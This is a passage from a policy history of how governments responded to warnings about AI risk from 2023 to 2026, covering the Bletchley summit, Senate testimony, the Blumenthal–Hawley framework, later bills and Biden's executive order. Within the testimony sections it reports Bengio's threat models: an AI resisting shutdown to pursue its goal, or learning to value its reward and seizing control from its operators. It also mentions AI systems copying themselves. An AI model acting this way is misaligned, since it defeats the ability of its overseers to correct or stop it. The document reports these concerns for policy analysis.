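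Britain still has no binding rules like the EU's for the most capable models. In September more than 70 members of Parliament asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A month later ministers proposed a new clause for a cyber security bill. It would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. This would give Britain some of the power it lacked when the companies refused to hand over their weights, but the bill had not passed by the end of November. Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they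 should cover.

### Sunak's other motives

Sunak had several reasons to take up AI safety, some of which had little to do with extinction. Britain had lost influence by leaving the European Union, and AI safety gave it a chance to bring together the United States, China and the EU. The press release announcing the summit could also be read as an advertisement to investors. In it, officials said that leaving the EU let Britain act "more quickly and agilely", that its AI sector was worth £3.7 billion a year to the economy, that OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened offices in London, and that Palantir, an American data company, would base its European AI work in Britain.

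Critics thought Sunak was courting AI companies. Talk of distant dangers, combined with a promise not to regulate, suited the companies, and ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) reports that many researchers and campaigners saw his position as a strategic move while the economy was weak. He chose measures that cost the companies little, as we would expect if he was trying to attract them. But a prime minister who sincerely thought the risk was serious but unlikely, and did not yet know how to regulate it, might have chosen the same measures.

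The approaching election is a less convincing explanation. Sunak was deeply unpopular and faced an election by January 2025, so he stood to gain from international attention. But he told voters not to worry about extinction, which he had little reason to do if he wanted to win votes on the issue. His attempt to lead the global response could also have backfired. The Institute for Government (2023) called it "a bold move" and "a risky one".

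Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that Sunak had chosen existential risk as the summit's subject to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7, which was preparing a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies. Even if this was one of his reasons, the scientists' warnings would still have mattered, because without them a summit on losing control of AI would have seemed eccentric.

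The Americans made it harder for Sunak to stand out. Biden signed his executive order two days before the summit, and his administration announced its own safety institute during it. One observer quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2023) called the timing "insensitive". A British official replied that Washington had told London about the institute months earlier and that the two governments had planned the announcement to coincide with the summit. Martin suggested instead that Britain's deadline had pushed the United States to act.

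Dragoș Tudorache, the AI Act's co-rapporteur, said that Sunak began to warn seriously about AI only after the pause letter in March. Until then, he told ITPro Today, everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". The dates are consistent with this. Ministers were still playing down the need for new rules on the day Fortune reported the letter, and Downing Street was discussing existential threats eight weeks later. But in those eight weeks Hinton also left Google, the G7 leaders discussed AI in Japan, and many more people tried ChatGPT. Tudorache was also exaggerating, because the British government had said in 2021 that it took the long-term risk of AGI seriously. He saw no sense in admitting that a risk was substantial and then doing nothing about it. Sunak had founded an institute, but Tudorache had the AI Act to promote and was unlikely to count anything short of a law as action.

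Sunak's private motives matter less in explaining what happened afterwards. Two later governments kept the institute he founded, and the present one has given it more money, although neither had any reason to protect his reputation. Other politicians and officials must have come to think the institute was useful.

### Whether talk of extinction distracted governments

Many critics thought that leaders who worried about extinction were neglecting the people whom AI was already hurting. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their two co-authors on the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* made an early version of this argument within days of the pause letter, which had cited their paper. They said the letter drew attention to imaginary powerful minds and away from real harms, including exploitation of workers, mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic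 media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted regulators to make companies open about their systems and accountable for what those systems did.

Critics of the summit made a similar complaint. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, said that AI was "already causing problems in the present" and needed democratic regulation. In a speech in London on the first day of the summit, Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, described an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" According to CSIS, most of the campaign groups that had come to London for the summit met at the British Library because they were not invited to Bletchley Park. Harris's office did help get some critics invited, including Alondra Nelson and the AI researcher Deb Raji.

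The charge depends on four premises. AI must already be doing serious harm. Governments must have limited time and money for AI, so that work on extinction leaves less for other work. Warnings about extinction must have shifted some of that time and money. And the displaced work must have been more valuable than the work that replaced it.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI is already doing harm. Dan Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, said when he published it that regulators could also deal with "urgent, ongoing harms". The last premise depends largely on how likely extinction is, which is what the two sides disagree about. A little neglect of other problems will seem worthwhile to someone who puts the chance at one in ten, but not to someone who thinks it is science fiction. Evidence can help to settle the remaining two premises, which concern limited resources and what governments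 did with them.

A government's time is limited in any one week, but the amount it gives to AI can grow. Suppose, for illustration, that warnings raise extinction's share of a government's attention to AI from 5 to 40 per cent. The share left for present harms falls from 95 to 60 per cent, but they still get more attention than before if the total grows by more than about 58 per cent. The critics are therefore right unless the warnings themselves brought enough new attention, beyond what ChatGPT would have brought anyway, to offset the smaller share for present harms.

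Martin, who disliked the more extreme warnings, compared them to a past fear in his own field. Ten or twenty years earlier, governments had worried in good faith about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", a single catastrophic attack through the internet. By his account in the Blavatnik School of Government piece, this diverted effort to a threat that proved almost non-existent, while governments paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws behind everyday theft, intimidation and disruption. Martin watched this from inside government, and his example shows that such a distraction can happen. But he gives no figures for the diverted effort, and the comparison holds only if fears about AI turn out to be as empty.

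Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Because the headlines were assigned at random, the increase can be attributed to them. In every group, people were more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

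In *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), Erich Grunewald looked for real-world evidence that the warnings about extinction had drawn attention or money away from AI's present harms. He considered the policies that governments had adopted since the warnings, internet searches, the Twitter followings of people who campaign on present harms, and the funding of their organisations. He also looked at the history of environmentalism, where worry about climate change might have crowded out other causes. He found no good reason to think this had happened with AI, though he called no single strand of evidence conclusive. He was writing at the end of 2023, before most budgets could have changed. Even if all these measures rose, the warnings could still have caused some distraction, since present harms might have gained even more if the scientists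 had not warned of extinction.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosophers Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk and colleagues reconstructed the argument that talk of extinction distracts governments, along with two other common objections. Critics had made the argument mostly in newspapers and on social media, so the philosophers set it out step by step to see what would have to be true for it to succeed. The argument is about what governments should prioritize. If talk of extinction did distract every government, that would be a reason to talk about it less, but it would not make extinction any less likely.

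The survey experiments address only part of the question. A respondent can give every risk the highest score, but a government has limited money and parliamentary time to divide among them. The participants also read a few headlines, whereas officials in 2023 heard from scientists and company heads for months. And once a government has hired specialists in biological weapons and hacking, they will keep looking for those kinds of danger long after the headlines have changed.

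Organisations can also respond better than individuals. A government can raise a budget, and a leader can use interest in one danger to talk about another. Guterres opened a briefing about online hatred with the scientists' warnings. Harris's remarks about ordinary people harmed by AI got an audience partly because the world's press had come to England for a summit about catastrophic risks from AI.

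Nobody seems to have collected the best evidence, which would compare spending and staff time on present harms before and after the warnings, in countries whose leaders took them up and in countries whose leaders did not. The British institute's decision in 2025 to stop focusing on bias resembles the shift the critics predicted, but it came nearly two years after the extinction statement, under a different government, and favoured crime and national security more than extinction. Late technical standards and industry complaints about cost explain the EU's delay to its high-risk rules better than von der Leyen's speech does, although the EU's decision not to delay its rules for the most capable models also resembles that shift.

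## What US senators took from the scientists

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, who had all signed the extinction statement, answered questions from a US Senate subcommittee for more than two hours on 25 July 2023. All three warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. Of the four senators who spoke, only the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, discussed the danger of losing control of AI. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a general law on AI.

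### Testimony as evidence

Expert testimony is evidence from a named specialist, given in this case under oath. Senators can ask the witness how sure he is, who pays him and what he would do in their place. Lying under oath is a crime, but making a wrong forecast in good faith is not. The oath therefore gave the senators some assurance that Bengio really had changed his mind about how close human-level AI was, but not that his new estimate was right.

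Lyzhov tested OpenAI's compute curve by comparing it with later models, and did not need to question the people who drew it. Nobody can check a witness's judgment this way, so the value of testimony depends on what the witness is asked.

The senators asked few hard questions about the forecasts. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript shows that no senator asked any of the three witnesses how he had arrived at his dates, or asked to see the calculations behind Bengio's statement that the right regulation might make a rogue AI 100 times less likely to appear. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, did press Amodei on how much of Anthropic Google owned, and Amodei agreed that a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10 per cent sounded about right.

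The panel was also one-sided, since it included no sceptic such as Yann LeCun. Seven weeks later the same subcommittee heard from a sceptic, William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of that hearing, he testified that uncontrollable AGI was "science fiction, not reality", because people would always decide how much power to give to AI. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so Dally had an interest in the answer. Bengio had written in July that loss of control might sound like science fiction but was "real computer science". The two men never appeared together, so the senators did not see them respond to each other.

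### Bengio's argument

Bengio began by saying he was surprised that ChatGPT could hold a written conversation that was hard to tell from one with a person, a milestone for machines that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had proposed in 1950. This had led him to shorten his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive to between a few years and a couple of decades. He worried most about the near end of that range, because he thought scientists, regulators and international bodies would need much more than five years to prepare.

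Bengio thought that human-level AI would take more than additional computing power. In his written testimony, he said that he and LeCun believed researchers had mostly worked out the principles of intuition but not those of reasoning, while Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known. Bengio's own research led him to believe that a breakthrough on reasoning could be close, which the senators had no way to check.

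Bengio then argued that a very capable system could be dangerous because its goals are separate from its skill at achieving them, so it can pursue a bad goal as easily as a good one. He compared setting a goal with writing a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, so a contractor can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose, a problem he thought any lawmaker would recognise. Researchers don't know how to give an AI system a goal without such loopholes. People usually close a loophole only after somebody has exploited it, and if the system is more capable than they are, the first exploit may do irreparable harm. A system may also work out that it can't achieve its goal if someone turns it off, and so try to prevent that.

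The contract comparison makes a convincing case that goals will have loopholes. It does not show that a system will have the means to do great harm by exploiting one. Bengio dealt with this separately, by asking what an AI would need in order to cause a major disaster. He grouped the conditions into four factors that governments could influence:

- Access: who may use or modify powerful AI, and under what rules.
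- Alignment: whether the system acts as its operators intend and in keeping with society's values.
- Intellectual power: how capable the system is, which depends on its algorithms, computing power and data.
- Scope of action: how much the system can affect, either directly, for example through the internet, or by influencing people.

He called these choke points. An AI that runs only a building's heating can do far less damage than one that controls weapons, however badly its designers specified its goal. If a disaster required failures on all four factors, and those failures were independent, halving the chance of each would make the disaster 16 times less likely. To make it 100 times less likely, the figure Bengio gave, regulation would have to cut each chance by about two thirds. That is a lot to expect of any regulator, and the failures are unlikely to be independent, since a careless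 company may get several things wrong at once.

Bengio then made three requests. The first was for national and international regulation, with licences, independent audits and limits on systems that posed unacceptable risks. The second was for far more safety research, with the world spending at least as much on it as on making AI more capable. The third was for work on defences against rogue AI, because some people would break any rule. Several highly secure laboratories in different countries would do this work under joint oversight, so that if one government stopped being democratic, it would not be the only one with the technology.

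### Trends without a chart

The witnesses seem to have made their case without charts. The stenographers noted laughter and nodding heads in July but no displays, whereas in September they recorded a poster as Blumenthal introduced his plan for legislation. The text of the written statements, which take up 41 pages of the printed record on GovInfo, does not refer to a chart or graph.

The scientists described trends in words. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) called the speed of progress the most important thing to understand about AI. He said one could roughly measure a system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it by their speed and by the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling roughly every year.

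Amodei did not multiply his figures together. Doing so gives growth of about 5.7-fold a year from his lowest figures and 20-fold from his highest. Over the two to three years he wanted the senators to plan for, total growth could therefore be anywhere from 32-fold to 8,000-fold. The number and speed of chips alone give 2.8- to 10-fold growth a year, a range that includes the fourfold growth in training compute that Sevilla and colleagues had measured.

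He also told the senators he had helped document this trend in 2018 and had seen it confirmed many times since. But the compute curve he and Hernandez published that year implied growth of more than elevenfold a year, faster than the top of the range he gave for chips in 2023. The upward trend had held up better than the 2018 growth rate, and he did not mention the difference.

Amodei's main concern was biological weapons. Anthropic and outside experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply the specialist knowledge that most people lack and would need to make them. They found that current models could supply some of it, though incompletely and unreliably. He said that, by "a straightforward extrapolation", there was a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all of it within two to three years.

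This extrapolation is less straightforward than it sounds, because Amodei's growth rates describe what goes into a model, while his warning was about what a model can do. He described one assessment of current models and gave no scores from earlier ones, so the senators could not see the trend he was extrapolating, though he offered them a more detailed private briefing. He did give Hawley a timeframe, saying he would plan for 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024.

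Blumenthal had read the testimony before the hearing. In his opening remarks, he said AI was accelerating because of "the quantity of chips, the speed of chips, the effectiveness of algorithms". Amodei had listed the same three factors in the same order, though Blumenthal left out the numbers. This is unusually direct evidence that trend data reached a politician, in this case through an expert's explanation.

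Blumenthal was less careful with the forecasts. He said that "a number of" the witnesses expected the worst biological dangers in two years, but only Amodei had given a timeline for them, and he had said two to three years. Later Blumenthal said the witnesses all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was perhaps just a couple of years away. Bengio replied that it could also take a couple of decades. In his written testimony, Russell had doubted that more data and computing power alone would lead to AGI, and had listed several breakthroughs that researchers still had to make.

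Russell's statement also included the most dramatic trend figure of the day, a 100-million-fold increase since 2012 in the compute budgets of the largest projects. He credited the figure to the investor Ian Hogarth. No senator mentioned it. Blumenthal instead read aloud Russell's anecdote about the physicist Lord Rutherford, who in a 1933 speech dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". In Russell's telling, Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction. The story is much easier to repeat than the figure, though both suggest that AI could advance faster than people expect.

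### What each senator took up

Blumenthal told the witnesses that he kept hearing AI described as "scary", in Connecticut and around the country. He said people fixed on the science-fiction image of a machine out of control. He thought the written testimony reinforced those fears, and he spoke of "potentially even human extinction". His first question, however, was about threats to the 2024 election, because he thought nothing focused Congress's attention better than an election. He also doubted that anyone would pause AI development, which he compared to a gold rush.

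Hawley described a different dystopia, in which one, two or three corporations control AI and become governments unto themselves. He asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, about what would happen to the chip supply if China invaded Taiwan, and about Kenyan workers who, according to The Wall Street Journal, had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent and sexual text for OpenAI. The Taiwan question led to the only exchange in which a forecast clearly bore on a practical decision. Amodei said that moving chip production to the United States might take five to seven years, while he expected some of the dangers in two or three.

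Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, worried about fake videos of candidates and criminals who imitate a grandchild's voice to ask for money. Bengio suggested making the penalties for counterfeiting people at least as severe as those for counterfeiting money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, asked about privacy and musicians whose work AI might copy. She said the country singer Martina McBride had refreshed a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman. The record lists a fifth senator, Jon Ossoff, who attended but did not speak.

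Klobuchar, Hawley and Blackburn never mentioned extinction, but this doesn't mean they rejected the warning. Each senator had only seven minutes a round, and Amodei had advised them in writing that long-term risks were too abstract to legislate on directly and that it might be best to start with nearer ones. Klobuchar and Blackburn also had practical reasons to ask about elections and privacy, because they sat on other committees or had bills of their own to promote.

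The senators agreed much more about what to do than about what the dangers were. Blackburn asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he answered, "No." Hawley wanted people to be able to sue AI companies. Many signatories of the pause letter had also disagreed about the dangers but agreed that governments should regulate AI.

Blumenthal had decided that an agency was necessary before the witnesses spoke, as he announced in his opening remarks, and Sam Altman had supported licences before the same subcommittee in May. Bengio and Russell gave Blumenthal a good argument for an agency. They said that Congress could not write every rule into law because nobody knew what rules AI would need in two or three years, but an agency could keep adding them. Russell cited the European Union, which had to write a new section of its AI Act to deal with large language models.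 Three months later, Sunak gave much the same uncertainty as a reason to delay legislation.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for an AI law. It followed several hearings with witnesses from industry and universities, according to Sen. Richard Blumenthal's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023). Comparing the July proposals with the framework's text, which AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces, gives a better idea of what the senators used than the timing does.

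| Proposal at the July hearing | Blumenthal–Hawley framework |
|---|---|
| Licences for developers of powerful AI | Included, under an independent oversight body |
| Safety tests before release, and audits | Included |
| Reports of serious incidents | Included |
| A way to shut down a dangerous system | "Safety brakes", but with a different emphasis |
| Power to recall dangerous systems | Not mentioned |
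| Much more money for safety research | Not mentioned |
| Laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI | Not mentioned |

Blumenthal and Hawley kept most of the proposed rules for companies but left out the proposed spending. They included only the first of Bengio's three requests, although Blumenthal had said at the hearing that a new agency should also invest in research on defences.

The meaning of "safety brakes" changed on the way into policy. In July, Blumenthal had used the term, which came from Microsoft, for Russell's proposal that companies must be able to terminate a system, for instance if it started to copy itself. The framework's examples of a brake are telling people when AI is making a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review. These would help someone refused a loan by an algorithm, but they would not stop a system spreading across the internet. The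 framework does not mention extinction or loss of control.

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would require licences for "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, but it sets no numerical limit. Some of its proposals came from sources other than the scientists. The section on liability builds on a bill that Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced before the July hearing, and the section on China proposes more of the export controls that the Biden administration had begun in 2022.

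Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the September hearing that the framework was a strong step in the right direction, and he endorsed both licences and an independent agency. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. At the hearing he said he also hoped for legislation by then, but Congress did not pass any.

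### Bengio at the Schumer forum

While Blumenthal was holding hearings, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, invited experts to a series of forums on AI that were closed to the public. The organisers devoted the forum on 6 December 2023 to risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Russell also took part, and *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) repeated some of the evidence from his July testimony.

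In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio wrote that GPT-2, the most advanced model of 2019, could not reliably count to ten, while similar but larger systems four years later could write software and give advice on intellectual topics. A senator with no technical training could understand this comparison more easily than an 11 per cent fall in prediction error.

The comparison is weaker as measurement. Bengio offered it to support a claim of "accelerating advances", but two points can only show that ability has risen. Showing that the rise is getting faster takes at least three points on the same scale, and counting and programming are not on the same scale. His statement also links to Epoch's page of measured trends, where a senator's staff could have found a proper series.

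Bengio explained how a system might acquire a bad goal. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they want and penalising behaviour they do not, but they cannot verify what goal the model learns. It may learn to value the reward itself. A sufficiently capable system might then take control from its operators to supply its own rewards. Bengio cited theoretical results for this conclusion. Critics commonly replied that a developer could unplug such a system. He answered that an unscrupulous developer might not want to, and that others might be unwilling to give up the money it was making them.

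Bengio's requests had also become more specific. He now wanted developers to prove that a potentially dangerous system was safe before they finished training it, as drug companies must do before selling a medicine. He also wanted regulators to have an off-switch they could use without the company's consent. He suggested using training compute to decide which systems to register, an idea he credited to Biden's executive order, issued five weeks earlier.

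### Congress from 2025 to December 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal brought loss of control back into their proposals in 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, developers of advanced AI would have to submit their systems for tests of whether people could turn them into weapons and whether they might escape control. The Department of Energy would run the programme and gather data to guide later regulation. Amodei had requested something similar in 2023, when he told Blumenthal that without ways to measure the risks, any regulator would be a rubber stamp.

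Legislators have since proposed far more than they have passed. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven had cleared committee in the House in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. That month Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A day later, Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced a similar effort in the House. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to President Trump's continued opposition to regulation.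 Hawley's 2023 complaint that technology bills never came to a vote was still largely true.

By early December 2026 Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before it, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones:

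- The revised FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm when their models act in unintended ways. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

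Trahan's bill has changed since June, when she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a co-sponsor. It provided for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depended on the developer's size, and was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's December version leaves stronger state laws in place.

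In 2023 Blumenthal named his witnesses and repeated their reasons. Obernolte introduced his bill by saying that AI was "advancing rapidly" and that the law would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He cited no scientist, incident or measurement in that statement. Sponsors no longer seem to need a Turing Award winner's backing for catastrophic risk to be taken seriously, even in a bill that promises to protect American innovation.

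The bills' contents suggest that incidents matter more now than they did in 2023. The SAFE AI Act's rule on unintended actions would naturally apply to cases like the 2026 attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and senators in 2023 had no comparable event to legislate about. But the Blumenthal–Hawley framework already included incident reporting, so a provision that fits a recent incident may predate it. The draft's limit on the growth of capabilities would depend most on measurement, since a regulator could not enforce it without an agreed way to tell how capable a model is and how quickly its successors are improving.

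## What moved the White House

Before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, he had heard about the dangers of AI from his science advisers, four chief executives, campaigners and Barack Obama, and had seen them portrayed in a Tom Cruise film. It is hard to attribute the order to any one of these influences.

A leader has acted on a warning only if it led him to do something he would not otherwise have done. A president could listen to a Turing Award winner the day before signing an order that his staff had drafted weeks earlier. The evidence about Biden is unusually good because his aides explained in interviews what had affected him, and his executive order is long enough to compare with each warning.

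### Requests for Hinton's help

Geoffrey Hinton told the Guardian that he had received a request to talk every two minutes since news broke that he had left Google. Royle lists the White House, Elon Musk and Senator Bernie Sanders among those Hinton was ready to advise. Sanders had recently proposed a tax on robots to protect workers, so he and the White House probably wanted different things from Hinton.

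Hinton expected to disagree with American officials, who he said inevitably had "a lot of concerns around national security". He suspected the Defense Department of thinking that it alone could be trusted with AI. He also called himself a socialist and objected to private ownership of "the means of computation". He had no policy to offer, and said he saw no solution for AI as simple as "stop burning carbon" was for climate change.

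Biden's aides do not mention a meeting with Hinton in their accounts of how the president learned about AI. In a speech at the Air Force Academy on 1 June, Biden said he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office and that some were very worried AI could overtake human thinking, but he did not name them. The White House's *Visitor Logs* for 2023 could show whether Hinton visited, but not whether he spoke to anyone by telephone. The request for Hinton's advice therefore shows that the White House was paying attention to him within days of his resignation, but not that he changed what it did.

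### The meeting of 4 May

Vice-President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House three days after Hinton's departure became public. The timing suggests a connection but does not establish one. In a 3 May article about the scientists' warnings, Fortune (2023) mentioned the coming meeting as a sign that governments were listening.

News of the meeting came out on 2 May, when Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023) quoted the invitation from Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser. Shepardson and Bose obtained the same letter for Reuters' *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House*. Neither article gives the letter's date, so the published record does not prove that Prabhakar sent it before 1 May.

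Vice President Harris very probably planned the meeting more than three days ahead. Ten senior officials attended, including the national security adviser and the commerce secretary, along with the heads of four companies, and assembling them all in three days would have been hard. The administration also had several announcements ready. It planned to spend $140 million on seven new research institutes and to issue guidance on how federal agencies should use AI (O'Brien and Boak, 2023, *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google*). Seven companies had agreed to let hackers test their models in public at a convention in Las Vegas that August. Officials could have prepared all this separately and added it to a hastily called meeting, but that seems less likely.

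In the invitation, Prabhakar told the executives that Biden had "previously made clear" that companies must make sure their products were safe before releasing them. Biden had met his science advisers on 4 April, and Miller (2023), in *Biden warns tech execs that they must ‘address the risks to society’*, reported that he used the meeting to tell companies they had to deal with the risks of their products. Asked whether AI was dangerous, Biden replied that this remained to be seen.

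In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), held the evening before the meeting, an unnamed senior official listed five kinds of risk: safety and security, civil rights, privacy, trust in democracy, and jobs. Her examples included driverless cars, cyberattacks, biased hiring and deepfakes. She did not mention extinction, loss of control or Hinton, though one reporter had asked about ways AI could "go haywire". But she argued that dealing with present harms would prepare the government for much more powerful technology later.

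Biden dropped in on the meeting and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". The discussion focused on being open about AI systems, testing them and protecting them from attack, according to the White House's official summary (2023). Dario Amodei, one of the four executives, later warned senators about biological weapons, so even if the president's staff never spoke to Hinton, they had direct access to people who feared a catastrophe.

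The White House may also have had a political motive. In *Google, Microsoft CEOs to talk AI with VP Harris*, an unnamed source told Fox Business that the White House wanted to raise Harris's profile before the election and was giving her more "winnable" projects. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, and the motive would at most explain why Harris led the meeting.

### What his aides said affected Biden

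In the spring of 2023 Prabhakar took a laptop into the Oval Office and showed Biden ChatGPT. Biden had recently given Bruce Springsteen a medal and joked about a legal dispute between Springsteen's home state, New Jersey, and his own, Delaware. Prabhakar's team asked the chatbot to explain the case to a six-year-old, write a legal brief about it and then turn it into a Springsteen song. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog Commander sitting behind the president's desk. In an interview with Steven Levy of WIRED, reproduced by Ben's Bites, Prabhakar recalled Biden saying he couldn't believe the technology could do that. She thought the main change in him over that period was "his sense of urgency".

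Levy dates the demonstration to March, while CNN's Diamond, in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, puts it in early April. Both dates are before Hinton left Google. If CNN's date is right, the demonstration came shortly after the pause letter made news, but Diamond also reports that AI had already been a clear priority in the West Wing for weeks.

Boak and O'Brien (2023) give the fullest list of influences in *Biden signing new AI order*, for which they spoke to Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. Only some of these influences would have required Biden to trust an expert.

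| What the aides described | Kind of influence | Danger it brought up |
|---|---|---|
| Fake images of Biden and his dog | Demonstration | Deception |
| Voice cloning from three seconds of audio | Demonstration | Deception and fraud |
| The government's slow response to social media | Analogy | Harm to young people's mental health |
| Two meetings of his science advisers about AI | Expert advice | Risks in general, along with benefits |
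| Two cabinet discussions | Closest to expert advice | Not reported |
| A film about a rogue AI | Story | Loss of control |

None of these is a measurement. The three seconds needed to clone a voice is a number, but it describes what the technology could do at one moment and shows no trend.

A demonstration is more useful than a warning to someone who cannot judge the technical argument. Biden could see that a computer could imitate him without deciding whether Hinton was more reliable than Yann LeCun. In remarks reported by Shivaram (2024), he said he had watched a deepfake of himself and wondered, "when the hell did I say that?" But a demonstration can only show what AI can already do. Nobody could show the president an AI escaping human control, so demonstrations tend to draw more attention to present dangers than to the ones the scientists feared most.

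The social media analogy suggests that a government which waits for proof of harm will act too late. Reed had a personal reason to find it convincing, because he had worked from 2015 to 2020 with Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns about children and technology. He rejoined it after leaving the White House, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. The group's founder, Jim Steyer, was one of the outside experts Biden met in San Francisco in June 2023. Steyer told the president that AI could worsen young people's mental health and that a few large companies should not decide its future, the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023) reported. At the same meeting, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, urged Biden to put public money into AI.

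Biden also discussed AI with Obama over lunch that month. Obama had been talking to company heads, campaigners and academics, and passed on advice, according to Good Morning America. He may have told Biden about some of the scientists' fears, but an aide who summarized these conversations did not say which dangers they covered.

The aides' list is better evidence of what Biden found memorable than of everything his staff considered. Zients and Reed were promoting a new policy when they gave their account, and a cloned voice makes a better anecdote than a graph does. Ambrose (2023) reported in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* that the science advisers' April meeting with Biden was private, so they may have shown him measurements that nobody mentioned afterwards. Ben Buchanan, who had found the scaling laws persuasive when he helped plan the chip controls, was also working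 on AI in the White House.

Diamond's June reporting is less polished and points mainly to ChatGPT. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked in the White House science office until the previous summer, said the chatbot had managed to "democratize the fear" by spreading specialists' existing concern to everyone else. A member of the government's AI advisory committee called it a wake-up call. Several people also credited Zients, who knew the technology industry and became chief of staff in February, just as ChatGPT was taking off. Senior officials had been meeting two or three times a week since early spring.

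### *Mission: Impossible* and the order

Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a sentient AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew, during a weekend at Camp David. Two days after he signed his executive order on AI, Hagy and Jones wrote in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* (2023) that the film had "helped inspire" it.

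Bruce Reed, who watched the film with Biden, told Boak and O'Brien that even if Biden had not been worried about AI beforehand, it would have given him "plenty more to worry about". The remark implies that Biden was already worried. Reed did not say that the film gave the president an idea, changed a provision or persuaded him to sign, and he may have been half joking.

The dates also make it less likely that the film prompted the order. It came out on 12 July, but officials had told Diamond in June that they were already preparing executive orders. Hagy and Jones themselves note that the order was months in the making and that nobody had said when Biden watched the film. The film could still have made him keener on a policy that was already under way. It is also the only item on the aides' list about an AI that people cannot control, which was the scientists' central fear and a danger that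 Hinton and Bengio had spent months explaining.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

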